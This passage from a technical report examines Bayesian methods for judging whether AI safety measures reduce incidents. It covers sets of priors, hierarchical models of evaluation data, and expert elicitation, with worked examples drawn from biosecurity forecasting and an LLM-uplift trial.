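Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for dependence between uses by adding one number to the model, λ, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals x, the probability of failure on a single use, then uses are independent. If λ is 1, a system that starts with a success never fails afterwards, so the probability of n clean uses is 1 − x however large n is.

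A simplified version of their calculation shows how much a small doubt matters. Take the earlier example with ε = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and θ = 0.5, and suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that failures cluster. The worst prior puts all of this 5% on a system with an unacceptable failure rate and λ = 1.

| Clean uses | Lowest confidence, independence certain | Lowest confidence, 5% doubt |
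|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 4,500 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.79 |
| 30,000 | above 0.999 | 0.33 |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 0.85 and then falls as more good results come in. Even a system with a failure rate of 0.0001 would probably have failed by 30,000 uses, so clustering becomes the better explanation for such a long run without failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao find the same reversal and conclude that testing is futile unless the assessor starts with enough confidence. They also find that a record with some failures can support more confidence than a record with none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

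A λ of exactly 1 is an extreme assumption, so I wouldn't take the eventual collapse too literally. But the drop from 0.94 to 0.84 at 3,000 uses comes from a doubt that most developers should have. They can reduce that doubt by spreading the test over unrelated users, tasks and weeks, which does more to rule out clustering than adding more similar sessions.

### Does evidence survive an update?

Developers also change their systems while they are counting incidents. Salako and Muhammad limit their 2026 results to the periods between significant software updates, which may be too short to provide much evidence if updates are frequent. A falling trend across many versions doesn't solve this, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, incidents can fall overall even though some updates made the system worse. The latest update could be one of these, and developers wouldn't know until the next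 failure.

Developers often respond to a failure by fixing the fault and restarting the count. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing (cited in Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to two versions of a system, or to one system in two cities. The assessor gives the usual probability θ that the old version's failure probability is at most ε, and adds a probability φ that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If φ is 1, all of that evidence carries over to the new version, which needs no further miles. If φ is 0.99, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and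 if φ is 0.8, about 170 million.

The last figure is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor started with a 90% belief that the old version met the engineering goal but gives the new version only an 80% chance of being no worse. An assessor with equally good reasons to believe that the new version meets the goal should state that belief directly.

For the earlier example, with 3,000 clean uses of the old version, θ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, the same formula gives 0.70 confidence in the new version before anyone has used it, compared with 0.94 in the old one. After 3,000 clean uses of the new version, confidence in it rises to 0.97. But if the old version had instead completed 30,000 clean uses, confidence in the untested new version would be only 0.17, because the most pessimistic explanation for such a good record is that the old version was nearly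 perfect and the update spoiled it.

Adding a safety measure is an update from an old version of the system to a new one. In this model, φ is the probability that the measure did not increase the incident rate. The assessor has to supply φ before doing the calculation, even though it is very close to what the developer wanted to establish from the data.

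## What has been tried on AI evaluation data?

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies sets of priors to large language models. Peter Popov and Xingyu Zhao, two of the researchers who assessed self-driving cars, also worked on this paper. Its method, HIP-LLM, combines a hierarchical model with a set of priors, as the analysis of the three developers does. But it estimates how often a model completes tasks successfully rather than the effect of a safety measure.

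### How HIP-LLM works

HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Suppose a model gets C of N tasks right in a subdomain where its true success rate is θ. The method assumes that

C ~ Binomial(N, θ)

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

μ ~ Beta(a, b)

ν ~ Gamma(c, d)

μ is the typical success rate in the domain, and ν determines how closely the subdomains cluster around it. A large ν means their success rates are nearly equal, so ν has the opposite effect to τ. The Gamma distribution is a standard choice for positive quantities, and its mean here is c/d. Subdomains in the same domain share μ and ν, so results in one affect the estimates for the others. The method treats different domains as independent.

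HIP-LLM gives each of a, b, c and d an interval, where an ordinary Bayesian analysis would use a single value. Each combination of values from these intervals is a different prior. For any threshold, HIP-LLM reports the lowest and highest posterior probability, across these priors, that the success rate is below that threshold. Plotted over all thresholds, these probabilities form two curves, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call a posterior envelope.

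The method then weights each subdomain by its share of real use. If the weighted success rate is p, the chance that the next n tasks all succeed is pⁿ. A model that succeeds 85% of the time has about a 20% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. This formula assumes that tasks are independent, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict the method to tasks that each start in a fresh session and exclude agents whose later tasks depend on earlier ones.

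### Finding the extremes of the set

The paper introduces sets of priors with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. The set contains every Beta(α, β) prior with α and β between 1 and 3. The posterior mean for the chance of heads is

(3 + α) / (10 + α + β)

which rises with α and falls with β. The lowest mean therefore comes from α = 1 and β = 3, and is 4/14, or 0.286. The highest comes from α = 3 and β = 1, and is 6/14, or 0.429. The published range is 0.31 to 0.38, which is wrong at both ends and only half as wide as it should be. The upper figure matches the mean for α = β = 3, as if the two parameters had to rise together.

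The paper's advice on turning beliefs into priors has a similar problem. In its example, an assessor thinks a model's typical success rate in reasoning is between 0.8 and 0.9, and the paper recommends letting a range from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But a = 8 with b = 4 gives a prior mean of 0.67, so the set includes priors with means well below the assessor's range. An analyst can avoid this by limiting the mean directly and choosing the prior's weight separately.

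For the three developers, the probability of a cut ranges from 0.924 to 0.989 across the coin example's set of priors. The lowest value comes from the prior that adds three imaginary incidents to the period with the measure and one to the period without it.

### HIP-LLM's experiments

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two sets of coding problems and two sets of reading questions. They let a and b range from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. The priors therefore cover a wide range of expected success rates, from 0.08 to 0.92. But the expected value of ν is never above 25, so each prior typically carries no more weight than about 25 imaginary tasks per subdomain, compared with hundreds or thousands of real ones.

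The software tries 160 combinations of a, b, c and d in each domain. This covers more priors than trying a few by hand, but the true envelope could still be somewhat wider than the one it finds.

The usage weights made a large difference for one model, GPT-4o. It answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55% on RACE-H, a harder multiple-choice set. Its overall accuracy on reading questions is 87% if RACE-H questions make up a tenth of its use, and 59% if they make up nine-tenths. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

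The paper's comparisons between models are less reliable. Claude Haiku 3.5 is last on RACE-H in the text but first in the table of accuracies, with 86%.

A simulation with a known answer compares HIP-LLM with three single-prior methods. One of them is the hierarchical method that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues introduced in *HiBayES* (2025). The simulated model attempted 1,900 tasks in four subdomains, and its true success rate was 0.586. With the correct usage weights, the results were:

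| Method | Median of the posterior | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior in each subdomain | 0.578 | 0.549 to 0.606 |
| Priors centred on the true rates | 0.580 | 0.554 to 0.604 |
| HiBayES | 0.575 | 0.546 to 0.601 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.574 to 0.582 | 0.545 to 0.610 |

Changing the prior moved HIP-LLM's median by 0.8 percentage points, while the 90% intervals are five to seven points wide. With 1,900 tasks, the choice among these priors matters much less than random variation in the answers. Weighting the subdomains by test-set size instead of true use lowered the median under the uniform prior by 0.5 points, more than half as much as changing the prior moved it.

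The true rate, 0.586, lies outside HIP-LLM's range of medians. This isn't a failure, because the range shows only how much the estimate depends on the prior. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also recommend the lower end of the range as a worst-case estimate for cautious decisions. This is a mistake because the lower end is a median, so half of its posterior lies below it. The lower end of the widest interval, 0.545, is a better estimate for cautious decisions.

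With ten times as many tasks, the range of medians shrinks to about a tenth of a percentage point. But some of the figures published for that case must be wrong, because two of the three ranges fall entirely outside their own 90% intervals.

### Frequentist and single-prior practice

Until recently, most developers reported test scores without a measure of uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024, Anthropic) proposed treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population. The standard error of an accuracy s on n questions is then √(s(1 − s)/n), which requires no prior.

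Miller also corrected for questions that come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Allowing for this made the standard error three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A developer's sessions are grouped in the same way, but Miller's correction fails with three developers because it estimates the variation between groups from the groups themselves, and three are too few.

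HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, replaces standard errors with a hierarchical Bayesian model. Luettgau and colleagues designed it partly for tests with fewer than 20 results. One of their examples is a safety rule that applies once a model scores above 25% on a test. The rule would apply to a model that scores 25.1% but not to one that scores 24.9%, although the two results are practically the same. A posterior distribution instead gives the probability that the true rate is above 25%.

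HiBayES could also estimate the effect of a safety measure. It can model Poisson counts and include a term for a change in testing conditions. If that term is β when the measure is on and 0 when it is off, e^β is the rate ratio. Luettgau and colleagues let the analyst choose the prior, and each run produces a single posterior. An analyst who wanted a range of posteriors would have to repeat the analysis with other priors.

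*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proves that its Bayesian method with a single uniform prior ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. The method does estimate uncertainty better when there are few trials. The paper also suggests using results from an older version of a model as prior data for a newer one, which helps only if the two behave alike.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a frequentist software package, although it concedes that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. NIST, the American standards institute, compares simpler estimates with hierarchical regression models in its report AI 800-3. The two gave similar accuracies, but well-specified regression models estimated the uncertainty more efficiently.

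### Replaying other priors on the same results

The clearest test of how quickly a prior loses its influence comes from Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They entered a competition to predict whether an AI system would succeed on test questions after seeing at most 31 of its earlier results on the same test. Their prior was a Beta distribution with mean m and a weight of two results. After s successes in n results, the prediction is

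(2m + s) / (2 + n)

They then kept the results fixed and changed only the prior, across 79 combinations of a system and a test, with eight random splits of each. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Prior mean | Prior weight | Brier score after 31 results | Average over all stages, from 0 to 31 results |
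|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1751 | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1742 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.1744 | 0.232 |
| Fitted to public data | 2 | 0.1742 | 0.200 |
| Fitted to public data | 8 | 0.1759 | 0.209 |
| Fitted to public data | 32 | 0.1919 | 0.229 |

After 31 results, the scores for the fitted mean and for five fixed means from 0.1 to 0.9 all lay between 0.17415 and 0.17508. The choice of mean made little difference because Ergun and colleagues chose weak priors, which count as two results out of 33 and so have 6% of the influence. A prior with a weight of 32 still has 51% of the influence after 31 results, and its score is clearly worse.

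The prior means fitted to 17.7 million public test results did no better on average than a prior mean of 0.5. Even a large amount of past data doesn't make a good prior if the past tests differ from the new one.

Priors with similar Brier scores can also lead to different decisions. Because outcomes are random, even predicting the true probability gives a Brier score above zero on average, and a prediction that is five percentage points off adds only 0.0025 to it. Suppose a system succeeds in 18 of 31 attempts. The probability that its true success rate is above one half is 0.73 with a prior mean of 0.1 and 0.88 with a prior mean of 0.9. A developer who required 80% confidence would reach opposite decisions under the two priors.

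### Why priors on τ do not wash out

In the replay experiment, each result is a direct observation of the success rate, so 31 results easily outweigh a prior equivalent to two results. With only three results, the same prior would have 40% of the weight in the estimate.

The prior on τ, the spread of the measure's true effect between developers, is in a similar position, because there are only three developers. Nobody observes their true effects directly either, and the standard errors are larger than most plausible values of τ. Replaying the three priors for τ from the pooling analysis on the same incident counts gives these medians:

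| Prior for τ | Median before the data | Median after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal(0.5) | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Half-normal(1) | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Uniform(0, 4) | 2.0 | 0.73 |

Nearly half of the initial difference between the two half-normal priors remains, compared with 6% after 31 results in the replay experiment. The uniform prior moves furthest because three similar rate ratios would be unlikely if τ were very large, but its final median is still 2.6 times that of half-normal(0.5). Ergun and colleagues could reduce the influence of the prior by collecting more results from the same system, but here more sessions at A, B and C would still leave only three developers.

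HIP-LLM has the same weakness. Each domain has only two subdomains, which provide little evidence about ν. This hardly affects the published estimates, because they cover only those subdomains and each has plenty of tasks. But ν would matter to someone predicting the success rate in an untested subdomain, just as τ matters to a fourth developer considering the measure.

A prior can also look vague and still assume almost no spread. Longjohn and colleagues analysed a set of image-recognition tests by giving a model's success rates across tasks a Beta(α, β) distribution. They gave α and β exponential priors with a mean of 10,000, chosen to allow a wide range of values. A Beta distribution is extremely narrow when its parameters add up to thousands, so before any data are seen, these priors give at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance that success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation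 of five percentage points or more. Large test sets can correct such an assumption, but data from three developers with 21 incidents could not.

With enough units, an analyst can estimate the spread from the data. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, do this to predict a model's performance over 60 attempts at a task after observing only five. The simple approach treats each task's observed success rate as exact. A task with a true rate of 95% has a 77% chance of five successes out of five, and the simple approach then predicts 60 successes in a row with certainty, although the real chance is 5%.

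Tironi and colleagues instead fit a distribution of success rates across all the tasks. This reduced the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points with 30 tasks, and from 13.7 to 1.4 with 3,600 tasks. The 3,600 tasks also involved different models and questions, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole difference. In another example with 30 tasks, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide, and the three developers supply only a tenth as many units.

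### From benchmarks to deployments

All these studies treat tasks or prompts as the sample, and most of them measure a model's performance. An evaluator can usually add more tasks easily, and can run the same prompts with and without a safety measure, with nothing else changed. A developer counting incidents before and after a change can't easily add more deployments or hold everything else constant.

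*JailbreakBench* is a benchmark that tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates a separate success rate for each of its requests by repeating them. The analysis gives a 90% probability that at least one harmful request gets an acceptable response less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a request could get a harmful answer on almost every attempt. Like other benchmark data, these results help find weak points but don't show how often real users make such requests.

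The same gap affects a test of a safety measure. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the harm from one kind of request and 10% of the harm from another. If each kind causes half of the harm in the test, the rate ratio is 0.5. If the second kind causes nine-tenths of the harm in a deployment, the rate ratio there is 0.82. Usage weights like those in HIP-LLM can correct for this if the developer knows the mix of requests. The test can then inform the prior for the measure's average effect, but a test on one system provides no evidence about τ, however many prompts it includes.

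In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) collected 6,639 real incidents from public databases and used language models to sort them into 20 categories of risk. Their Bayesian model corrects each category's count for incidents that the language models misclassified or missed. It estimates how common each category is, so it can't show whether a safety measure reduced any of them.

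In the data drawn from news reports, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement, for 16 of the 20 categories, of the share of incidents that the classifiers found. They used a Beta(1, 101) prior for that share, which has a mean of about 1% and a central 90% interval from 0.05% to 2.9%. Before any other evidence, the true number of incidents could therefore be anywhere from 34 to about 2,000 times the number found. Repeating the analysis with a set of priors for that share would show how far the ranking of risks depends on this one assumption.

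One search of the preprint server arXiv, limited to work since June 2025, found no study that applies a set of priors to a safety measure's effect on incidents in deployment. The search was too narrow to show that none exists.

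## When do priors elicited from experts fail?

Nobody has a record of many past AI safety measures, each tried at several developers, from which to build a prior for the next one. An analyst who wants something better than a uniform prior usually has to ask people who know the technology and turn their beliefs into a probability distribution, a process called *elicitation*. It can work well, but experts often read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so even dozens of priors built from their answers can all miss the truth.

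### From questions to a distribution

Few people can draw a curve for a log rate ratio, so a good analyst asks experts about things they could count, such as how many incidents there would be with the measure for every 100 without it. The analyst asks for a median, which the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and for two more *quantiles*, usually a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

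Suppose an expert answers 50, with a low value of 20 and a high value of 125. Both are a factor of 2.5 away from 50, so the answers exactly fit a normal distribution for ln ρ with mean ln 0.5, or −0.69, and standard deviation ln 2.5 / 1.645, or 0.56. This prior gives a probability of 0.89 that the measure reduces incidents. If the effect is the same everywhere, combining this prior with the three developers' 6 and 15 incidents raises the probability to 0.988. The expert's three answers have about as much weight in that result as 16 incidents would.

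Medical statisticians use elicitation for diseases so rare that a trial can recruit only a few dozen patients. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* describes how 15 experts on a childhood disease of the blood vessels agreed on answers to four questions (0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3). These answers determined a Beta distribution for the remission rate on the standard drug and a normal distribution for the relative effect of a newer one. According to *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, which covers the same trial, the experts' opinion about the remission rate was equivalent to data from only 5 patients, but their opinion about the relative effect was equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug.

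Those experts reached their answers through discussion, as in the Sheffield method, which Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues developed. Each expert first answers alone. A facilitator then shows everyone the answers, the experts discuss why the answers differ, and the group agrees on the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after listening to them. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* reports a similar process with 11 specialists in Crohn's disease. Some changed their answers because they had misunderstood a question, and others because they had now seen the published evidence. Discussion fixes mistakes like these but also makes the experts' answers less independent.

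Roger Cooke's method, the classical model, tests the experts instead. Besides the real questions, each expert answers test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Experts score well on *statistical accuracy* if the true values fall inside and outside their ranges about as often as the stated probabilities imply, and on *informativeness* if their ranges are narrow. The analyst gives more weight to experts with a higher product of the two scores. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the truth on 4 of 10 test questions, that is strong evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated expert would miss that many or more only about 1% of the time.

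Most experts do badly on tests of calibration. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a test of statistical accuracy that only 5% of well-calibrated experts would fail. The differences between experts were also too large to be luck. The researchers shuffled answers at random among the experts in each study, and in 20 of the 49 studies the real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies.

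On test questions held back from the weighting, performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, mainly because they gave narrower ranges with little loss of accuracy. But the weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 test questions, seven experts' weights ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which 13 questions the researchers used. An analyst can't replace the testing by picking eminent people, because good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, according to Cooke in the magazine Resources.

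### One prior or several?

Once several experts have answered, the analyst can keep their priors as a set or combine them into one. To combine them, the analyst should average the probabilities, not the quantiles. Averaging quantiles is easiest, but Cooke and colleagues call it a common and rather severe mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, a range that is as narrow as either expert's and that both consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a mixture that spans 0 to 11.

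But a mixture can hide disagreement, as it can with priors for τ. Suppose a second expert is as uncertain as the first but expects no effect, with a median of 100 incidents and a range from 40 to 250. Given the same data, the probability that the measure cut incidents is 0.924 under the second expert's prior and 0.988 under the first's. An equal mixture of their priors gives 0.967. If a decision requires 0.95, the mixture meets the requirement even though the second expert's prior does not.

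A mixture's answer always lies between those of its components, so equal weights and Cooke's weights only give different points within the range the set already covers. However, the range can narrow if the analyst gives an expert zero weight and drops them from the set. This may be a reasonable way to shrink the set if there are good test questions, but otherwise keeping every expert is safer.

A set of experts' priors includes only the disagreements that those experts have. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (Brownstein, Louis et al., 2019) describes a 1990s trial of a drug meant to prevent a brain infection in people with HIV. Five experts gave their priors while the trial was running, before seeing any results. All five were optimistic, and two put all their probability on outcomes much better than they expected from a placebo. The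 drug did not significantly reduce infections, and patients who took it died at 2.5 times the rate of the control group.

Neither a mixture of the experts' priors nor a set of them would have helped, because no expert had assigned enough probability to harm. When Brownstein and colleagues reran the trial's monitoring with the elicited priors, they found that the trial would have stopped later because the priors conflicted with the data.

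### Forecasts of epidemic risk

Few elicitations about AI safety measures have been published, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run two on a related subject. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

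The experts also considered another scenario, in which AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. Their median was then 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The ratio of the second median to the first is 0.32, a cut of about two-thirds. An analyst who used this as an elicited rate ratio for the pair of measures would be using a ratio that no expert estimated. It also doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and it can't be checked, because nobody will ever observe the scenario both with and without them.

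*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected models to pass the virology test after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already passed it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the median forecast was more than five years too late.

If the experts' conditional forecast were reliable, estimates of the epidemic risk should then have risen to about 1.5%. Later in 2025, the institute asked a different group a very similar question, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The second group may have had good reasons for its lower estimate, such as doubts that a written test measures practical skill. Still, an analyst who had used the first group's conditional forecast as a prior would have started with a risk five times the second group's median.

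### A trial of access to models

The later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), asked 77 people to predict the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology laboratory tasks over eight weeks, either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Before the results were available, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete the three main tasks.

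Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial itself in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, including the success rates they assumed when planning it.

| Prediction or result | Without models | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All biosecurity and virology experts, median | 20% | 40% | 2.00 |
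| All 77 respondents, median | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every predicted ratio in the table is above 1, meaning that models help, but the observed ratio is below 1. A set of priors containing only the predicted ratios, from 1.33 to 2.25, would rule out any ratio below 1, and no amount of data could correct that.

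Even if each prior has some spread, the result still depends mostly on the forecasts, because the trial had so few successes. Suppose the set contains normal priors for the log ratio, with medians equivalent to ratios from 1.33 to 2.25 and 90% ranges that extend a factor of 2 either side of the median. After the trial's results, the probability that models help is between 0.65 and 0.92 across this set, compared with 0.36 under a flat prior.

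It would be easy to conclude that the forecasters got the direction wrong, but the counts don't support that. Hong and colleagues recorded 4 successes among 77 people with models and 5 among 76 without. The standard error of the log ratio is roughly

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

which gives a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.2 to 2.8. The interval in the trial paper, calculated by a better method, is 0.24 to 2.62. Every predicted ratio is inside both. If models really multiplied the success rate by 2.25, 4 or fewer of the 9 successes would still be in the group with models about 10% of the time. The result is only about three times as probable if models have no effect as it is if the ratio is 2.25.

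The predicted success rates themselves were much less accurate. In the group with models, a rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes, and the chance of 4 or fewer would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, a result that low would occur only once in about 280 trials. Without models, the overall median of 12% was too high but not badly contradicted, since it gives a 9% chance of 5 or fewer successes. The virologists' 30% was far too high.

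The choice of scale therefore affects how badly the forecasters seem to have failed. They expected models to add 15 percentage points to the success rate. A rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from −9 to +6 points, so the data contradict that prediction, though they are compatible with the predicted ratio. For safety measures, errors in the predicted baseline rate matter more when interpreting a clean record than in a before-and-after comparison, where the baseline rate cancels.

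Other results suggest that the forecasters may have been right about the direction of the effect. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial in an unplanned analysis and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a large benefit on computer-based tasks. One of the people who ran the trial warns, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that such trials may understate real-world effects because participants can be slow to learn how to use the models.

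The mistaken levels also left the trial with too few participants. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants to give a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. With the low success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that overestimates its baseline incident rate will likewise plan too short a counting period to learn whether its measure works.

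### Why experts can be wrong together

Shared information probably explains much of the agreement among the forecasters. METR points out that by early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anyone who followed the subject would have known about such results and could reasonably have inferred that models would help novices too. If the correlation between the forecasters' errors were 0.5, the 77 forecasters would be equivalent to about two independent ones, according to the formula for grouped observations.

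Asking more experts doesn't necessarily help, even when their errors are independent. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning that a few are enormous. The average forecast may never stabilize as the panel grows, because one more extreme forecast can move it again.

Agreement among experts can also make a set of priors far too narrow. After 65 of the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts, Parry and colleagues asked them what would happen if somebody repeated the trial with newer models in 2026. For the group with models, the middle half of the forecast success rates lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, the only result in that range is 5 successes, which would happen only 18% of the time even if the true success rate were 7%.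 The range describes how much the forecasters' best guesses differ, not how uncertain the result is, and an analyst who built a set from best guesses alone would confuse the two.

Even when experts give ranges, Cooke and colleagues' results suggest that many of the ranges will be inaccurate, and a range that is too narrow gives the prior too much weight. Suppose the expert who expected the measure to halve incidents had given a range of 32 to 79 incidents instead of 20 to 125, which is half as wide on the logarithmic scale. The prior would then carry as much weight as 63 incidents, three times as many as the three developers recorded, instead of 16.

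Outdated knowledge is a particular problem with AI. METR reports that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The forecast for the virology test was out of date almost as soon as the institute collected it. An expert's view of a safety filter may be based on attacks that were common a year ago. A prior elicited today will also become outdated, so the analyst should record its date and the versions of the model and the measure that the experts had in mind.

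The people who know a safety measure best are often those who built it, and they have a stake in its success. Brownstein and colleagues note that some optimism may be needed to motivate a trial, but that the priors in their example were probably too optimistic for monitoring a real one. In a French trial of a psychotherapy for migrants' children, *Assessment of transcultural psychotherapy to treat resistant major depressive disorder*, the researchers excluded specialists in that therapy when they elicited the prior. They also made a more pessimistic version by halving the expected benefit. For an AI safety measure, the analyst could ask engineers at other companies, or people whose job is to attack such systems, although they would know less about how the measure works.

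The prior can also depend on how the analyst interprets the experts' answers. *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* elicited priors for the effect of having pharmacists help doctors' practices reduce medication errors, a measure resembling an AI safety monitor. The researchers interpreted the same 15 experts' answers in an optimistic and a conservative way. For one type of error, both priors were centred on an odds ratio of 0.74, but the conservative one was wider. Analysts can include both in a set with little extra work.

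Experts do better on questions where they regularly learn the answer. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials* asked clinicians how likely current intensive-care trials were to succeed, and their median predictions broadly matched the low success rate of past trials. Many large trials in their field have reported results, mostly negative. AI developers seldom publish how well a safety measure worked in deployment, so engineers have had little chance to check their expectations. The same lack of results makes it hard to write test questions for Cooke's method. A developer could start by asking its engineers to predict next month's incident counts and recording how accurate they were.

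### When the data contradict the prior

*Prior-data conflict* occurs when the observed data would be very surprising if the prior were right. Often the posterior doesn't become less certain as a result. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) gives an example in which an engineer expects a component to last 9 weeks on average and gives that guess the weight of two observations. Two components then fail after 1 and 2 weeks. The updated estimate is 6.4 weeks, and the posterior is narrower than the prior. An engineer who expected 7 weeks and saw failures after 6 and 7 weeks would end up with almost the same posterior, although the data in that case agreed with the prior.

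This happens because the standard calculation takes a weighted average of the prior guess and the data. The weights are the same whether or not the two agree, and every observation increases the calculated precision.

Some sets of priors have the same weakness. Suppose experts think that a measure removes between a half and three-quarters of incidents. In terms of p, the chance that a given incident falls in the period with the measure, this is a prior mean between 0.2 and 0.33. If every prior in the set is a Beta distribution with weight *w*, then after n incidents the width of the range of posterior means is

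w × (0.33 − 0.2) / (w + n)

This formula doesn't depend on how the incidents are split between the two periods, so the range is equally wide whether the data confirm the experts' view or contradict it.

*Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) describes a remedy, which is to let the weight vary as well as the mean. If the data agree with the experts, it makes little difference how much weight the experts get. If they disagree, heavily weighted priors stay near the experts' view while lightly weighted ones move towards the data, and the range gets wider. For a weight between w₁ and w₂, the width becomes

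w₂ × (0.33 − 0.2) / (w₂ + n) + d × n(w₂ − w₁) / ((w₁ + n)(w₂ + n))

where d is the distance from the observed proportion to the nearest prior mean in the set. When the data fall inside the experts' range, d is zero and the second term disappears.

| Incidents with the measure, out of 21 | Posterior mean of p, weight 10 | Posterior mean of p, weight 5 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.31 |
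| 11 | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.37 to 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.55 to 0.59 | 0.46 to 0.64 |

In the last row, incidents rose from 6 to 15 although the experts expected a large fall. With a fixed weight, every posterior mean is above 0.5, which indicates an increase, and the range is as narrow as in the first row. With a varying weight, the range is almost three times as wide as in the first row and includes both an increase and a decrease. The wider range better reflects the analyst's uncertainty about whether the experts were wrong or the rise was due to chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses sets of priors with a varying weight so that a wider range can warn operators of a dangerous situation.

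Contamination classes can also widen when the data are surprising, as they did after the even split of 10 and 11 incidents. More generally, Al-Labadi and Evans show that the inferences they study are robust to the choice of prior when there is no prior-data conflict, but may not be when there is. An analyst should check for conflict before relying on a narrow range.

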